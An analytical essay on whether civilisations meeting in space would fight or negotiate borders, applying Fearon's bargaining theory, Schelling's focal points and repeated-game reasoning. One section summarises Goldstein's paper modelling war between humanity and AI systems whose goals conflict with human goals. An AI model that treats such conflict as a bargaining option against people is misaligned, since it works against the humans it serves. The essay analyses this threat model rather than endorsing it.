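Given these limits, Wiblin advises the defender to draw the hydrogen out of its stars and divide it among billions of habitats on changing orbits, each with enough fuel for billions of years. The defender should also place telescopes and probes throughout the galaxy and far outside it, track anything too large or fast to be natural, and destroy self-copying machines before they spread. The habitats would use energy somewhat less efficiently than Dyson spheres, so the defender would give up some usable energy even if nobody attacked.

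Wiblin concludes that attacking a civilisation prepared this way would almost certainly leave the attacker worse off. Even an agent that wanted only to make paperclips would end up with more of them if it defended its own galaxy and left its neighbours alone. Whoever settles a galaxy first would then probably keep it, much as Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests for star systems.

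The conclusion has exceptions. A young or careless civilisation that still clustered around stars and planets could suffer terrible damage from a surprise attack. An attacker might also value destruction for its own sake. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and thinks its neighbour causes a lot of it. It would want to take resources away from its neighbour even if it gained none itself. Wiblin adds that an attacker with a specific demand might get what it wanted using fewer resources by negotiating.

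### Checking the numbers

Two of the figures for the beam weapon are wrong, though the errors don't affect the argument. Wiblin says that blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules and that the beam would do it in a few microseconds, but at 10³⁵ watts it would take a millisecond.

The other error concerns how narrow the beam can be. All beams spread out as they travel, and physics sets a lower limit on the size of the spot they make:

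spot radius ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ aperture

According to the critique, Millidge's analysis has laser arrays about 1,000 kilometres wide hitting spots a few hundred kilometres across. At a wavelength of 1 micrometre, an array of that width would make a spot with a radius of 29 million kilometres. A spot with a radius of 100 kilometres needs an aperture (array width) of about 290 million kilometres, nearly twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A spot as large as the Earth needs 4.5 million kilometres. The critique overestimates the aperture needed, putting it at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which would give a spot with a radius of 30 to 300 metres.

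The beam weapon is still possible in principle after the correction. A Dyson sphere built 1 AU from its star would be 2 AU across, which is wide enough if lasers all over it emitted in step. Keeping them in step to within a fraction of a micrometre across 300 million kilometres would be extraordinarily difficult, but no known law of physics forbids it. The correction matters much less for defensive lasers, which fire over shorter distances, so if anything it favours the defender. An array 13 kilometres wide, for example, could put a 100-metre spot on a projectile one light-hour away.

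The critique also disputes that deflecting projectiles is easy. It estimates that a defender would need about 10²⁰ joules to make a million-tonne projectile miss a 100-kilometre target, if the projectile is one light-hour away and moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light. But that is less than a millionth of the projectile's kinetic energy, and the Sun emits as much in under a microsecond.

A more serious problem is that the example gives the defender too much time. The projectile takes 4,000 seconds to cover the last light-hour, but the light that reveals it takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, which leaves the defender 400 seconds. A laser fired immediately would reach the projectile about 210 seconds before impact, so the push would have to be about 19 times as strong as in the example. This would still take only a tiny fraction of the launch energy, but the defender would have to notice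 the projectile and have a laser ready.

We can be less confident that conquest would use more resources than it gained, because Wiblin doesn't add up what each side would use. An attacker could sweep a narrow beam across the sky instead of widening it. Suppose destroying a habitat takes a pulse of 4 × 10¹⁰ joules per square metre, enough to boil away an iron wall more than half a metre thick. Sweeping the whole face of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across would then take as much energy as all the stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way emit in roughly 90 million years. Many stars shine for billions of years, so an attacker might eventually recover that energy. Walls 100 times as thick would raise the figure to 9 billion years.

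At this distance, a prepared defender would therefore still be very hard to destroy, and war would be slow and consume a lot of resources. Whether it would be worth those resources depends on how well the defender armours its habitats, how fast it replaces them and how patient the attacker is.

### How the balance changes with distance

Sandberg thinks war is unlikely on some scales but not on others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Someone on Mars would have months to get out of the way of a missile from Earth. Attacks between stars may be difficult at first but become easier as civilisations learn to travel that far. A conflict across a galaxy might again take too long to organise. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe rules out war between some regions.

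Sandberg also suggests that the more an attacker knows about an opponent, the less energy it needs. An attacker that knew exactly what an opponent believed could win them over with a letter. With a little less information, it could aim a laser at the opponent's heart, and with less still, it would have to blow up the whole area. Sandberg therefore worries less about explosions than about computer viruses and persuasive ideas.

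The distance a moving habitat might have strayed from its expected path grows in proportion to the age of the attacker's information, so the area to search grows with the square of that age. An attacker whose information is ten times as old must search 100 times the area.

Distance may not protect everything, though. In the discussion under Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, one commenter put the probability that space favours defence at about 80 per cent, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can defend them with little effort. But the commenter added that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they couldn't change course quickly enough. If so, a civilisation would have to give up those structures to be safe, and defence would take far more resources than its lasers and telescopes alone.

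The commenter's other worry was chain reactions that destroy large volumes of space. An attacker might make stars explode or collapse into black holes, or trigger vacuum decay. Under some theories, empty space may not be in its most stable state. If a small region fell into a more stable one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter guessed a roughly 40 per cent chance that some agent could cause this, but treated it as a separate question from defence because nobody gains resources from it.

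That distinction is sensible for predicting conquest, but it doesn't help an agent whose garden lies in the path of the destruction. Sandberg points out that even vacuum decay would stay local, because the expansion of the universe would stop it from reaching everywhere. A civilisation spread across regions that could no longer reach one another might therefore survive, but an agent with one star system, or even a million neighbouring galaxies, would not. Only extremely wide expansion offers any protection from this danger.

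### Scorched earth

An army that burns crops and stores as it retreats leaves the invader little to live on. Sandberg lists scorched earth strategies like this among the things that could prevent war in space. An agent would prepare to ruin its own star system so that an attacker would gain almost nothing by conquering it. Suppose the system is worth 100 units to an attacker and conquest uses up 20, for a net gain of 80. If the agent can destroy 90 per cent of the value before it loses control, the attacker gets only 10 units and ends up 10 worse off than before.

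Destroying much of a star system quickly would be difficult. Blowing the Earth apart would take as much energy as the Sun emits in several days. Jupiter would take well over a century of the Sun's output, and the Sun itself, which holds more than 99 per cent of the solar system's mass, would take tens of millions of years of it. The matter would also still exist afterwards, and an attacker that wanted iron might even benefit from finding a planet already broken into pieces.

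The threat works better for things that are valuable because of how they are arranged, such as machines, records and living things. An agent could destroy these in moments. They might also be the only things in the system that an expander with billions of other stars could not easily get elsewhere.

Scorched earth deters only an attacker that wants what the defender would destroy. An attacker that fears the agent wants it gone, and one that hates it may also want everything it has made gone. Both would welcome the destruction. Preparing for it is also dangerous, since a false alarm could lead the agent to destroy the territory it meant to protect.

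An attacker that does want resources could weaken the threat by offering to spare the garden and take everything else. If the agent could trust this offer, it would have little reason to refuse, because it values the rest of the system only for the safety it provides.

### A defender with one star system

Millidge assumes that the two civilisations are equally strong, which, according to the critique, makes the result circular. An agent with one star system might face an expander with billions of times its resources, based only a few light-years away. The table compares an attacker five light-years away with one in another galaxy. The last row uses the same pulse strength as the earlier example of sweeping a galaxy.

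| | Five light-years away | 2.5 million light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when a beam arrives | 10 years | 5 million years |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed | 7 months | 280,000 years |
| Longest warning at 99 per cent of light speed | 18 days | 25,000 years |
| Aperture for an Earth-sized spot | 9 kilometres | 4.5 million kilometres |
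| How far a habitat may have strayed after a change of 1 kilometre per second | 2 AU | 17 light-years |
| Time for one Sun-like star's output to sweep that area | 1 year | 250 billion years |

A planet would be almost defenceless against a neighbour's beam. Its orbit is predictable, and the full output of one Sun-like star could blow it apart within days. The array would have to be much wider than 9 kilometres to handle so much power, but aiming it would not be difficult. Sandberg calculated that a Dyson sphere could boil away planets many light-years off, while people on spacecraft that moved at random would be safe, because the attacker would see only where they had been years before. Judging by the table, they might not be safe for long. If they changed their velocity by 10 kilometres per second instead of 1, the sweep would take 100 years.

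Projectiles are also harder to stop at this range. In *Colder Wars*, Gwern accepted that a planet with good telescopes and an enormous laser could defeat any plausible fleet. The planet can bury its defences, use its oceans to absorb heat and see the ships coming. But a guided asteroid can also carry buried lasers, and it only has to last until impact. Blowing it up at the last moment doesn't help much, because the pieces have the same total mass and are still moving towards the planet.

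A defender could counter the attack Gwern describes by deflecting the asteroid early, but a small defender may not have enough time. A sentinel one light-year from home would give about 40 days' warning of a projectile at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and less than four days' warning at 99 per cent. The agent would need sentinels on every side, and would also have to watch its own comets and asteroids. Gwern cites an estimate of about 70,000 bodies more than 100 kilometres across in the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy objects beyond Neptune.

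An expander willing to keep fighting would eventually win, but denial requires only that winning not be worth the resources it takes. If an attacker had to spend more than ten units to overcome each unit of defence, an agent that spent a tenth of its system's resources on defence would make conquest take more than the whole system contained, however much the expander already owned. Nobody knows what the ratio would be at five light-years. In the deflection example, the projectile carried tens of thousands of times as much energy as the defender needed to deflect it, even with only 210 seconds left. Against a beam aimed at a planet, the attacker could easily have the advantage. An expander that attacked from fear or hatred might also spend more than the system was worth.

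The agent's prospects therefore depend partly on whether the thing it values can move. If its goal concerns a particular planet, it has to protect one of the easiest targets. If it only wants to keep a garden, it could put the garden in a mobile habitat and leave the star behind. Running a trillion-watt garden on fusion for a billion years would take about 50 billion tonnes of hydrogen, roughly a fifth of the mass of Halley's Comet. The habitat would need hardly any territory, but it would have to keep changing course, and a telescope close enough could still detect its waste heat.

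## Negotiated borders instead of war

Defence increases the resources lost in conquest, and any such loss gives both sides a reason to settle. If they can roughly foresee how a war would end, they can agree on something close to that result and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. An agent with a local goal would need only a border around a very small territory.

### The bargaining range

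Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that know war is costly don't always find an agreement of this kind. Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, A gets *p* − *a* from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war. If A's share is *x*, B keeps 1 − *x*, which beats war for B whenever *x* is below *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer peace for any share that satisfies

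*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

These shares make up the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so a range exists whenever war costs anything.

If A's probability of winning, *p*, is 0.7 and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting, A expects 0.6 from a war and B expects 0.2. Both sides would do better than war with any border that gives A between 60 and 80 per cent of the territory. A would profit from war in this example, but it would profit more from a peaceful share of 70 per cent.

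The result holds even if neither side is kind or fair, which is useful when strangers meet. It assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that the border can be drawn anywhere and that neither side likes gambling, so each values a guaranteed half of the territory at least as much as an even chance of getting all or none of it.

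### A strong attacker and a small holder

An agent with one star system can keep all of it, even against an expander that is almost certain to win a war, if conquest would use up more of the expander's resources than the system is worth. Suppose the expander's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.99, and the resources it would use up, *a*, are worth 1.2 systems. War would then bring an expected loss of 0.21 systems (*p* − *a* = −0.21), so the expander would rather leave the agent alone. If conquest would use up only 0.3 systems' worth of resources, the expander would accept no less than 69 per cent of the system.

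An agent with a local goal might give up everything except its garden if it could trust the expander to spare the garden. Let *g* be the garden's share of the system's value, as the expander measures it. The expander would then get 1 − *g* without fighting, so a deal is possible whenever *p* − *a* is less than 1 − *g*. If the expander is certain to win, a deal requires only that it would lose more by fighting than the garden is worth to it. A garden that used a billionth of the system's resources would meet this condition even if the expander lost very little by fighting.

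The bargaining range doesn't determine which of the possible agreements the sides will reach. In one of Fearon's models, A takes a share and B must either accept the loss or go to war to reverse it. A does best by taking *p* + *b*, the most that B will tolerate. With the earlier numbers, A gets 80 per cent of the territory instead of 60. An expander could take the outer part of the agent's star system in the same way.

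In a 2022 post collected in *Our Future*, Hanson expects little war between expanders and civilisations that stay small, because their abilities would be so unequal. He may be right, but this is not very reassuring, because an agent that is sure to lose a war may surrender its garden without fighting.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Fearon identified three reasons why two rational states might fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war: private information that they have a motive to misrepresent, commitment problems, and indivisible goods. Commitment problems, in which one side would later gain by breaking the agreement, are probably the hardest to solve between interstellar civilizations.

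Private information matters because each side may overestimate its chances. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1, then A demands at least 0.6 and B at least 0.5. Together they demand at least 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. In general, the range disappears when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by at least the total cost of the war.

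Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so they could in principle resolve a disagreement about those chances by telling each other what they know. But each can gain by exaggerating its strength to get a better deal, or by hiding its plans to fight better. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own largely untested army. Russia made no real concessions because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack.

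War can happen even if both sides agree on who is likely to win. Suppose both know that *p* is 0.7 and that A's losses from war would be 0.1, but A thinks B's losses are equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. A can safely demand 0.75. If it demands 0.95 instead, B gives way if its losses would be high and fights if they would be low, so A gets an average of 0.775. If A is rational, it will demand the larger share and accept an even chance of war.

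B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, since it would say the same if its cost were high. In July 1914, the German foreign secretary dismissed Russian warnings in advance as likely "blustering". A signal is more convincing if a less determined side would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising an army may qualify, but Fearon points out that such signals can raise the risk of war.

An agent with a local goal also has trouble proving its motives. It can tell the expander that it wants only its own region, but an agent secretly preparing to expand would say the same. Its history may be more convincing. An agent that wanted galaxies would lose most of them by waiting, so if it clearly could have expanded but stayed home for a hundred million years, that is good evidence that it doesn't want them.

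Old civilisations may also have fewer technological secrets. In *Our Future*, Hanson guesses that expanders would come close to the limits of technology within a few million years. Each side could then work out what the other's weapons might do, but would still have to estimate their number and location.

### When the prize can't be divided

Half a garden may be worthless to an agent whose goal is to preserve all of it. Suppose that this goal requires half of a disputed territory, that the attacker's chance of winning a war, *p*, is 0.7, and that the attacker's losses from war would equal 0.1 of the territory's value. The attacker won't accept less than 0.6 of the territory, which leaves the agent at most 0.4, too little for its goal. The agent might prefer to fight, because war would give it a 30 per cent chance of keeping the garden.

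Fearon accepted that indivisible goods could in theory cause war, but doubted that they often do. States can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility never removes the bargaining range. War over an indivisible good gives each side a chance of winning it, but both suffer losses from the fighting. Drawing lots with the same odds would give each side the same chance without those losses.

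In the example, the sides could do even better than copying the odds of war. They could hold a lottery in which the agent either keeps the half it needs or gets nothing, and the attacker takes the rest. If the agent's chance of winning is *k*, the attacker gets 1 − 0.5*k* on average, which is more than the 0.6 it expects from war if *k* is below 0.8. The agent could therefore have an almost 80 per cent chance of keeping its garden, compared with 30 per cent in a war.

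To settle a dispute over something indivisible by lottery, the two sides would need a random event that neither could rig, and the loser would have to accept the result. An agent that lost the draw would still have its weapons and nothing else to protect, and an attacker that lost would be as strong as before, so either could still fight. Powell concluded for this reason that indivisibility is a commitment problem.

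Indivisibility is also less likely when the two sides want different things. A particular planet may be irreplaceable to the agent but only a source of iron to the expander, which could take another planet instead. But no division of land would satisfy an expander whose own goal was all or nothing, for example one that refused to tolerate any independent power inside its territory.

### War between AI and humanity

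Humans may encounter a very different kind of mind much sooner, in the form of AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with human goals, and the ability to anticipate what others will do. Goldstein argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong in this case: disagreement about who would win, rapid shifts in power, and a lack of shared conventions for limiting a conflict.

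In Goldstein's model, war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent, each expects to get 0.4 of the original resources by fighting. The paper gives the bargaining range for A's share as *p*(1 − *d*) to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), where *p* is A's chance of winning, but the second expression is B's expected share from war. This error doesn't affect the argument. The upper end should be the largest share B would let A have, 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which makes the range in this example 0.4 to 0.6.

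Several of Goldstein's reasons for disagreement also apply to first contact. The two sides would never have fought each other. A weapon that worked on one kind of body or machine might do nothing to another, and the sides might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The argument about rapid growth in AI capabilities applies less well if both civilisations have reached the limits of technology, though it would apply if either were still young.

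Civilisations that meet in space could negotiate a border more easily than humans and AI systems could, because each would already occupy its own territory. AI systems might run in data centres inside human cities, leaving no obvious line between the two sides. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a dispute could be about its borders instead of about everything.

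Goldstein excludes AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans, because bargaining models don't apply when the two sides are as unequal as humans and ants. In Fearon's terms, as the difference in power grows, the stronger side's chance of winning, *p*, approaches 1 and its cost of fighting, *a*, approaches 0, so the expander has no reason to settle for less than the whole territory. An agent with one star system might be too weak to bargain unless its defences or its ability to retaliate kept *a* well above zero.

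### How a border would grow

Two expanding civilisations would meet along a border that grows over time. Suppose they start at the same time from homes 2*L* apart and both spread at a fraction β of the speed of light, in space that is not expanding. Their frontiers first touch halfway between the homes. The border then spreads outwards from that point as a flat disc, because every place on it is equally far from both homes.

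If distances are in light-years and times in years, the frontiers reach a point on the border at distance *y* from the first meeting after √(*L*² + *y*²)/β years. News of the first meeting gets there after *L*/β + *y* years. The news arrives before the frontiers only if

*y* > 2*L*β/(1 − β²)

At half the speed of light, this distance is 1.33*L*. At any shorter distance, the settlers meet the other side before news of the first meeting can reach them. The table shows the results for homes a billion light-years apart.

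| | 50 per cent of light speed | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first meeting at which news overtakes the frontiers | 670 million light-years | 4.7 billion light-years | 50 billion light-years |
| Time between first sight and first meeting, for settlers at the frontier | 330 million years | 29 million years | 2.5 million years |
| Time left when a message sent at first sight reaches the other frontier | 110 million years | 1.5 million years | 13,000 years |

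The settlers would therefore have some time to talk, provided they could understand each other, but they couldn't consult their home worlds. If both sides expand at half the speed of light, observers on each home world first see the other side's expansion just as the frontiers meet, a billion years after the start. A question sent home from the first meeting would take another billion years to be answered, and by then the border would extend nearly 870 million light-years from that point. Each side therefore has to settle most of its border rules before contact and send them with its settlers.

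In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) gives a similar warning about settlers from a single civilisation. Nobody can enforce coordination over such distances, so bad or missing ground rules could lead to enormous waste once the settlers lose contact with one another.

An agent that stayed home would have a much smaller border, a shell around one star system. It could send a message to settlers five light-years away and get a reply in ten years, so distance would hardly slow negotiations. But those settlers might be following instructions that left their home world hundreds of millions of years earlier, so the agent's safety could depend on a rule the expander adopted before it knew the agent existed.

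If one civilisation starts later, the border is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the latecomer, instead of a flat plane, as Olson (2016) showed in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*. Olson's model includes the expansion of the universe and assumes that whoever reaches a place first owns it. Suppose the homes are 3 billion light-years apart and the latecomer starts as soon as it sees the earlier civilisation. If both expand at half the speed of light, the latecomer eventually gets about 35 per cent of the volume it could have had alone, by Olson's formula. Its share falls to 6 per cent if both expand at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and to 0.6 per cent at 99 per cent.

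These results are bad for an agent that wants galaxies, but the same rule protects an agent with a local goal, because that agent reached its own star system first. If expanders reliably followed the rule, the agent could wait at home and rely on a border instead of taking more territory.

However, the model assumes the ownership rule. Olson justifies it on the grounds that self-copying spacecraft could fill a galaxy in less time than it usually takes to travel between galaxies, so two civilisations would rarely share one. This explains why a latecomer would find a galaxy full, but not why it would respect a claim to one star system in an otherwise empty galaxy. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize claimed resources, partly because the owner could threaten to destroy them. Both assumptions are more plausible for a full galaxy than for a single system, and an expander might believe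 that reaching the galaxy first gave it a right to the whole, and treat the agent's star as a minor obstacle.

### Focal points

Two sides that can't negotiate may still agree on a border if one line stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious solutions focal points. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies on a map. Each commander wanted as much land as possible without a battle, and had to draw a line without talking to the other. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the armies would fight. A river ran across the map, and 14 of 22 people on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew their line exactly along it. Those who chose another line almost never matched.

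The river worked because the map had only one, while it had too many roads for any to stand out. Even so, two people chosen at random from these two groups would both have picked the river only about 39 per cent of the time. Schelling's subjects did better at splitting $100, where 36 out of 40 asked for exactly half. A border that runs past millions of galaxies would need a rule much more obvious than choosing the river, or settlers would clash in many places.

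A rule can keep the peace even if nobody thinks it is fair. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates this with a game in which two players decide whether to claim something worth, say, 99. A player who claims it alone gets it, but if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In two stable outcomes, one player claims and the other defers, and either outcome could represent ownership. In a third, with no agreed owner, each player claims with probability 0.99. They fight 98 per cent of the time, and on average neither gains anything.

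"Keep what you reached first" is a promising rule for deciding who owns a place. Settlers can usually see who already occupies a place, so they can apply the rule without a shared language, a survey of the other side's empire, or instructions from home for each case. But nothing in Myerson's game favours this rule over "the stronger side claims and the weaker side defers", which is just as stable, and every civilisation has probably noticed differences in strength.

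Two expanders with similar technology might avoid the strength rule because it would be hard to tell who was stronger. Sandberg lists nearly equal technology and flat borders, where neither side partly surrounds the other, among the things that could prevent war in space. An agent with one star system would be completely surrounded and obviously weaker, so it would have to hope that the expander applied the same rule to small neighbours as to large ones.

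Goldstein adds that focal points often depend on similarity. Armies can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities. Schelling's subjects also shared a culture, while civilisations of separate origin might have little in common except mathematics and physics. Both civilisations might think of simple rules such as equal shares or first arrival, but each would also have to expect the other to choose the same rule.

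The agent could try to make its border stand out by announcing it. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same letter, and one proposed a letter just before the organiser stopped all communication. Of nine people who received such a proposal, eight chose the proposed letter, since no other letter stood out. If the agent had broadcast the same small border for millions of years, an approaching expander might have heard no other proposal. The broadcast would also reveal where the agent lived, which is dangerous if some listeners attack whatever they find.

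### Mediators that stay small

A third party can supply a focal point too. Schelling described a dispute between a person who has lost $16 and the person who found it. A mediator suggests to both that the owner take $11 and the finder $5. Each must then write down a claim, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than $16. All eight people who played the owner and all seven who played the finder followed the suggestion, although the mediator had no power over them.

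In a 2021 post collected in *Our Future*, Hanson proposed that civilisations that don't expand could send messages telling expanding ones what to expect at their borders and giving them a common reference point. Before two expanders meet, both may have received messages from dozens of the same quiet civilisations. Each could also work out when the other would have received a message, because a signal from a known place spreads in every direction at the speed of light. This matters because a suggestion works only if each side expects the other to follow it.

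Hanson thinks the messages would be more credible if sending them took a lot of resources, but he does not say how a quiet civilisation could prove that it meant them. The proposal would also work only if quiet civilisations were common, lasted long enough and recommended compatible rules. If dozens of mediators made different suggestions, none would stand out as the obvious one to agree on, just as no single road stands out among the many on Schelling's map.

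An agent with a local goal could be one of these mediators. It would have an obvious interest in recommending that everyone keep what they reached first, but the expanders could know this and still follow the advice, because each would gain from any rule that kept them from fighting each other. They would have less reason to apply the rule to the mediator, because sparing it would save only the resources needed to conquer one star system, while avoiding a war with another expander could save each of them many galaxies.

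## Making agreements hold across light-years

Two civilisations can agree on a border that both would prefer to a war and still end up fighting, because one would later gain by breaking the agreement. No court can enforce the agreement, so each side has to judge whether the other will still want to keep it in a thousand or a million years.

### Shifting power

A side that expects to become weaker may attack now, even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Suppose A and B share a territory that yields one unit of resources in each of two periods. A would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. War permanently decides who owns the territory and reduces its yield by 10 per cent from then on.

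If A attacks at once, it expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 units and B expects 0.36. If A keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period, B could expect 0.72 from fighting and will accept no less, which leaves A at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth no more than 1.28 to A, so A attacks. Both would do better if A kept 75 per cent of the territory in both periods, since A would then get 1.5 units and B 0.5. But A knows from the start that by the second period B would be strong enough to demand more than 25 per cent.

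Fearon used a longer version of this model to explain preventive war. Even if it doesn't expect an attack, the weakening side fights to avoid the worse peace terms it would have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 feared what a stronger Russia would be able to demand in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint would have been worth little, because Russia would have had a strong incentive to demand more once it could.

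Powell showed that war follows if the rising side's expected payoff from fighting grows by more than peace would save from one period to the next. In the example, B's expected payoff grows by 0.36 and peace saves only 0.2. If two very patient sides bargain indefinitely, generous terms in the first period hardly matter, and the declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys 10 per cent, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough, but if it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. Defences that make war more destructive therefore also make agreements more stable.

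The advantage of striking first can have the same effect. Suppose each side would win 60 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 40 per cent if it waited, and war again destroys 10 per cent. Each side can then expect 0.54 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both that much. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to attack first. Waiting ten years for each reply gives the other side many such chances.

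### Whether mature technology would keep power stable

Two civilisations that had reached the limits of technology could not surprise each other with new inventions. This would remove one of the most dangerous kinds of shift in power, since sudden changes leave little time to renegotiate. Goldstein's example is Iraq's nuclear programme, which led Israel to bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

But power also depends on what each side has built nearby, and this could change quickly at first contact. The first probe to reach a neighbouring star might weigh one tonne, while the agent would have a fully developed star system. If the probe's machines doubled their mass every year, they would weigh as much as the planet Mercury in under 70 years. At a distance of five light-years, that is enough time for about seven questions and answers.

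For those few decades, the agent would be the stronger side locally but would know this could not last, so it would have a reason to destroy the settlers on arrival. This would probably be a mistake, because destroying one probe would gain the agent nothing permanent if the rest of the expander's civilisation sent more. However, the settlers could not be sure the agent would see it this way, so they might attack first or arrive in much greater numbers.

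Fearon points out that a rising side can sometimes prevent an attack by limiting its own growth. The settlers could agree to build very little near the agent until the two sides reached terms. The agent could check this with telescopes, though it would see any violation five years late. If the machines doubled every year, they could have grown 32-fold by then.

A peace agreement can shift power if it transfers territory with military value. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. An agent that hid its second-strike force among its outer comets would face the same problem if an expander asked for the comets and promised to spare the garden.

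In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, giving up territory doesn't lead to war if each small piece changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side keeps making demands that the other is just willing to accept. An agent with a local goal, such as keeping a garden, could still lose the garden as the last piece. If one piece would change the balance a great deal, the weaker side may fight to keep it.

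### Punishment that arrives late

Two sides that deal with each other repeatedly can enforce an agreement themselves, because each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. In each period, a side gets *R* if both cooperate, *P* if both cheat, and *T* if it alone cheats, with *T* > *R* > *P*.

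Suppose each side cooperates until it learns that the other has cheated, and then cheats forever. Let δ be the value today of one unit that arrives next period. Permanent cooperation is worth *R*/(1 − δ). If cheating goes unpunished for *n* periods, the cheater gets *T* in each of those periods and *P* in every period afterwards, which is worth

[*T*(1 − δⁿ) + *P*δⁿ]/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if *R* is at least *T*(1 − δⁿ) + *P*δⁿ. Rearranging this gives

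δⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Cooperation therefore holds if a unit of payoff received when the punishment starts is worth at least half as much as one received today. The table applies this test to different distances, with a period of one year and assuming that news of the cheating and the response to it both travel at the speed of light.

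| Distance between the two sides | Delay before punishment | Highest yearly discount at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years | 10 years | 6.7 per cent |
| 100,000 light-years | 200,000 years | 1 part in 290,000 |
| 1 billion light-years | 2 billion years | 1 part in 2.9 billion |

A human investor would pass only the first of the three tests. But an agent that wants its garden to last for billions of years has no obvious reason to value later years less than earlier ones, so its discount factor δ could be extremely close to 1. Patient agents can therefore cooperate despite very long delays.

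Even a perfectly patient agent has to allow for the chance that the relationship will end. If that chance is one in a million each year, δ is 0.999999. Cooperation then survives a delay of 200,000 years, where δⁿ is 0.82, but not a delay of two million years, where δⁿ is 0.14. More tempting violations are harder to prevent. If *T* were 21 instead of 5, δⁿ would have to be at least 0.9, and the longest workable delay would fall from about 690,000 years to about 105,000.

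This reasoning works for violations that the victim survives, such as settling a few stars on the wrong side of a border, but not for conquest, because a conquered agent can't respond by ending cooperation. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can't protect them, however long they expect to live in the same town, because the first betrayal ends those dealings.

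Patience makes conquest more attractive. Suppose conquest uses up *C* units once and then gives the conqueror *W* in every period instead of the *R* it would get from cooperation. The attacker gains from conquest if *W* − *R* is greater than *C*(1 − δ), where δ is its discount factor. If cooperation yields 3 units a year, conquest yields 3.1, and the war uses up 50, any attacker whose δ is above 0.998 gains from conquest. An attacker with a δ very close to 1 would fight for almost any permanent gain.

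Powell notes that a state may also prefer war if deterring an attack forever would use more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. If conquering the agent would use up 1.2 star systems' worth of resources, an expander that used a thousandth of a system's resources each year to guard against it would have used as much after 1,200 years. If watching the agent took only a billionth of a system's resources each year, this would take 1.2 billion years. An agent that is easy to watch therefore gives its neighbours less reason to attack, but being easy to watch conflicts with keeping a hidden force for retaliation.

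### Reading the other side's source code

Artificial agents might be able to show each other the programs that make their decisions. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the earliest cooperative example to work from 1984.

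That example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching because any other program would make the other player's program cheat. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, even adding a comment that has no effect on what the program does would end cooperation. Two civilisations of separate origin are unlikely to write identical code by chance.

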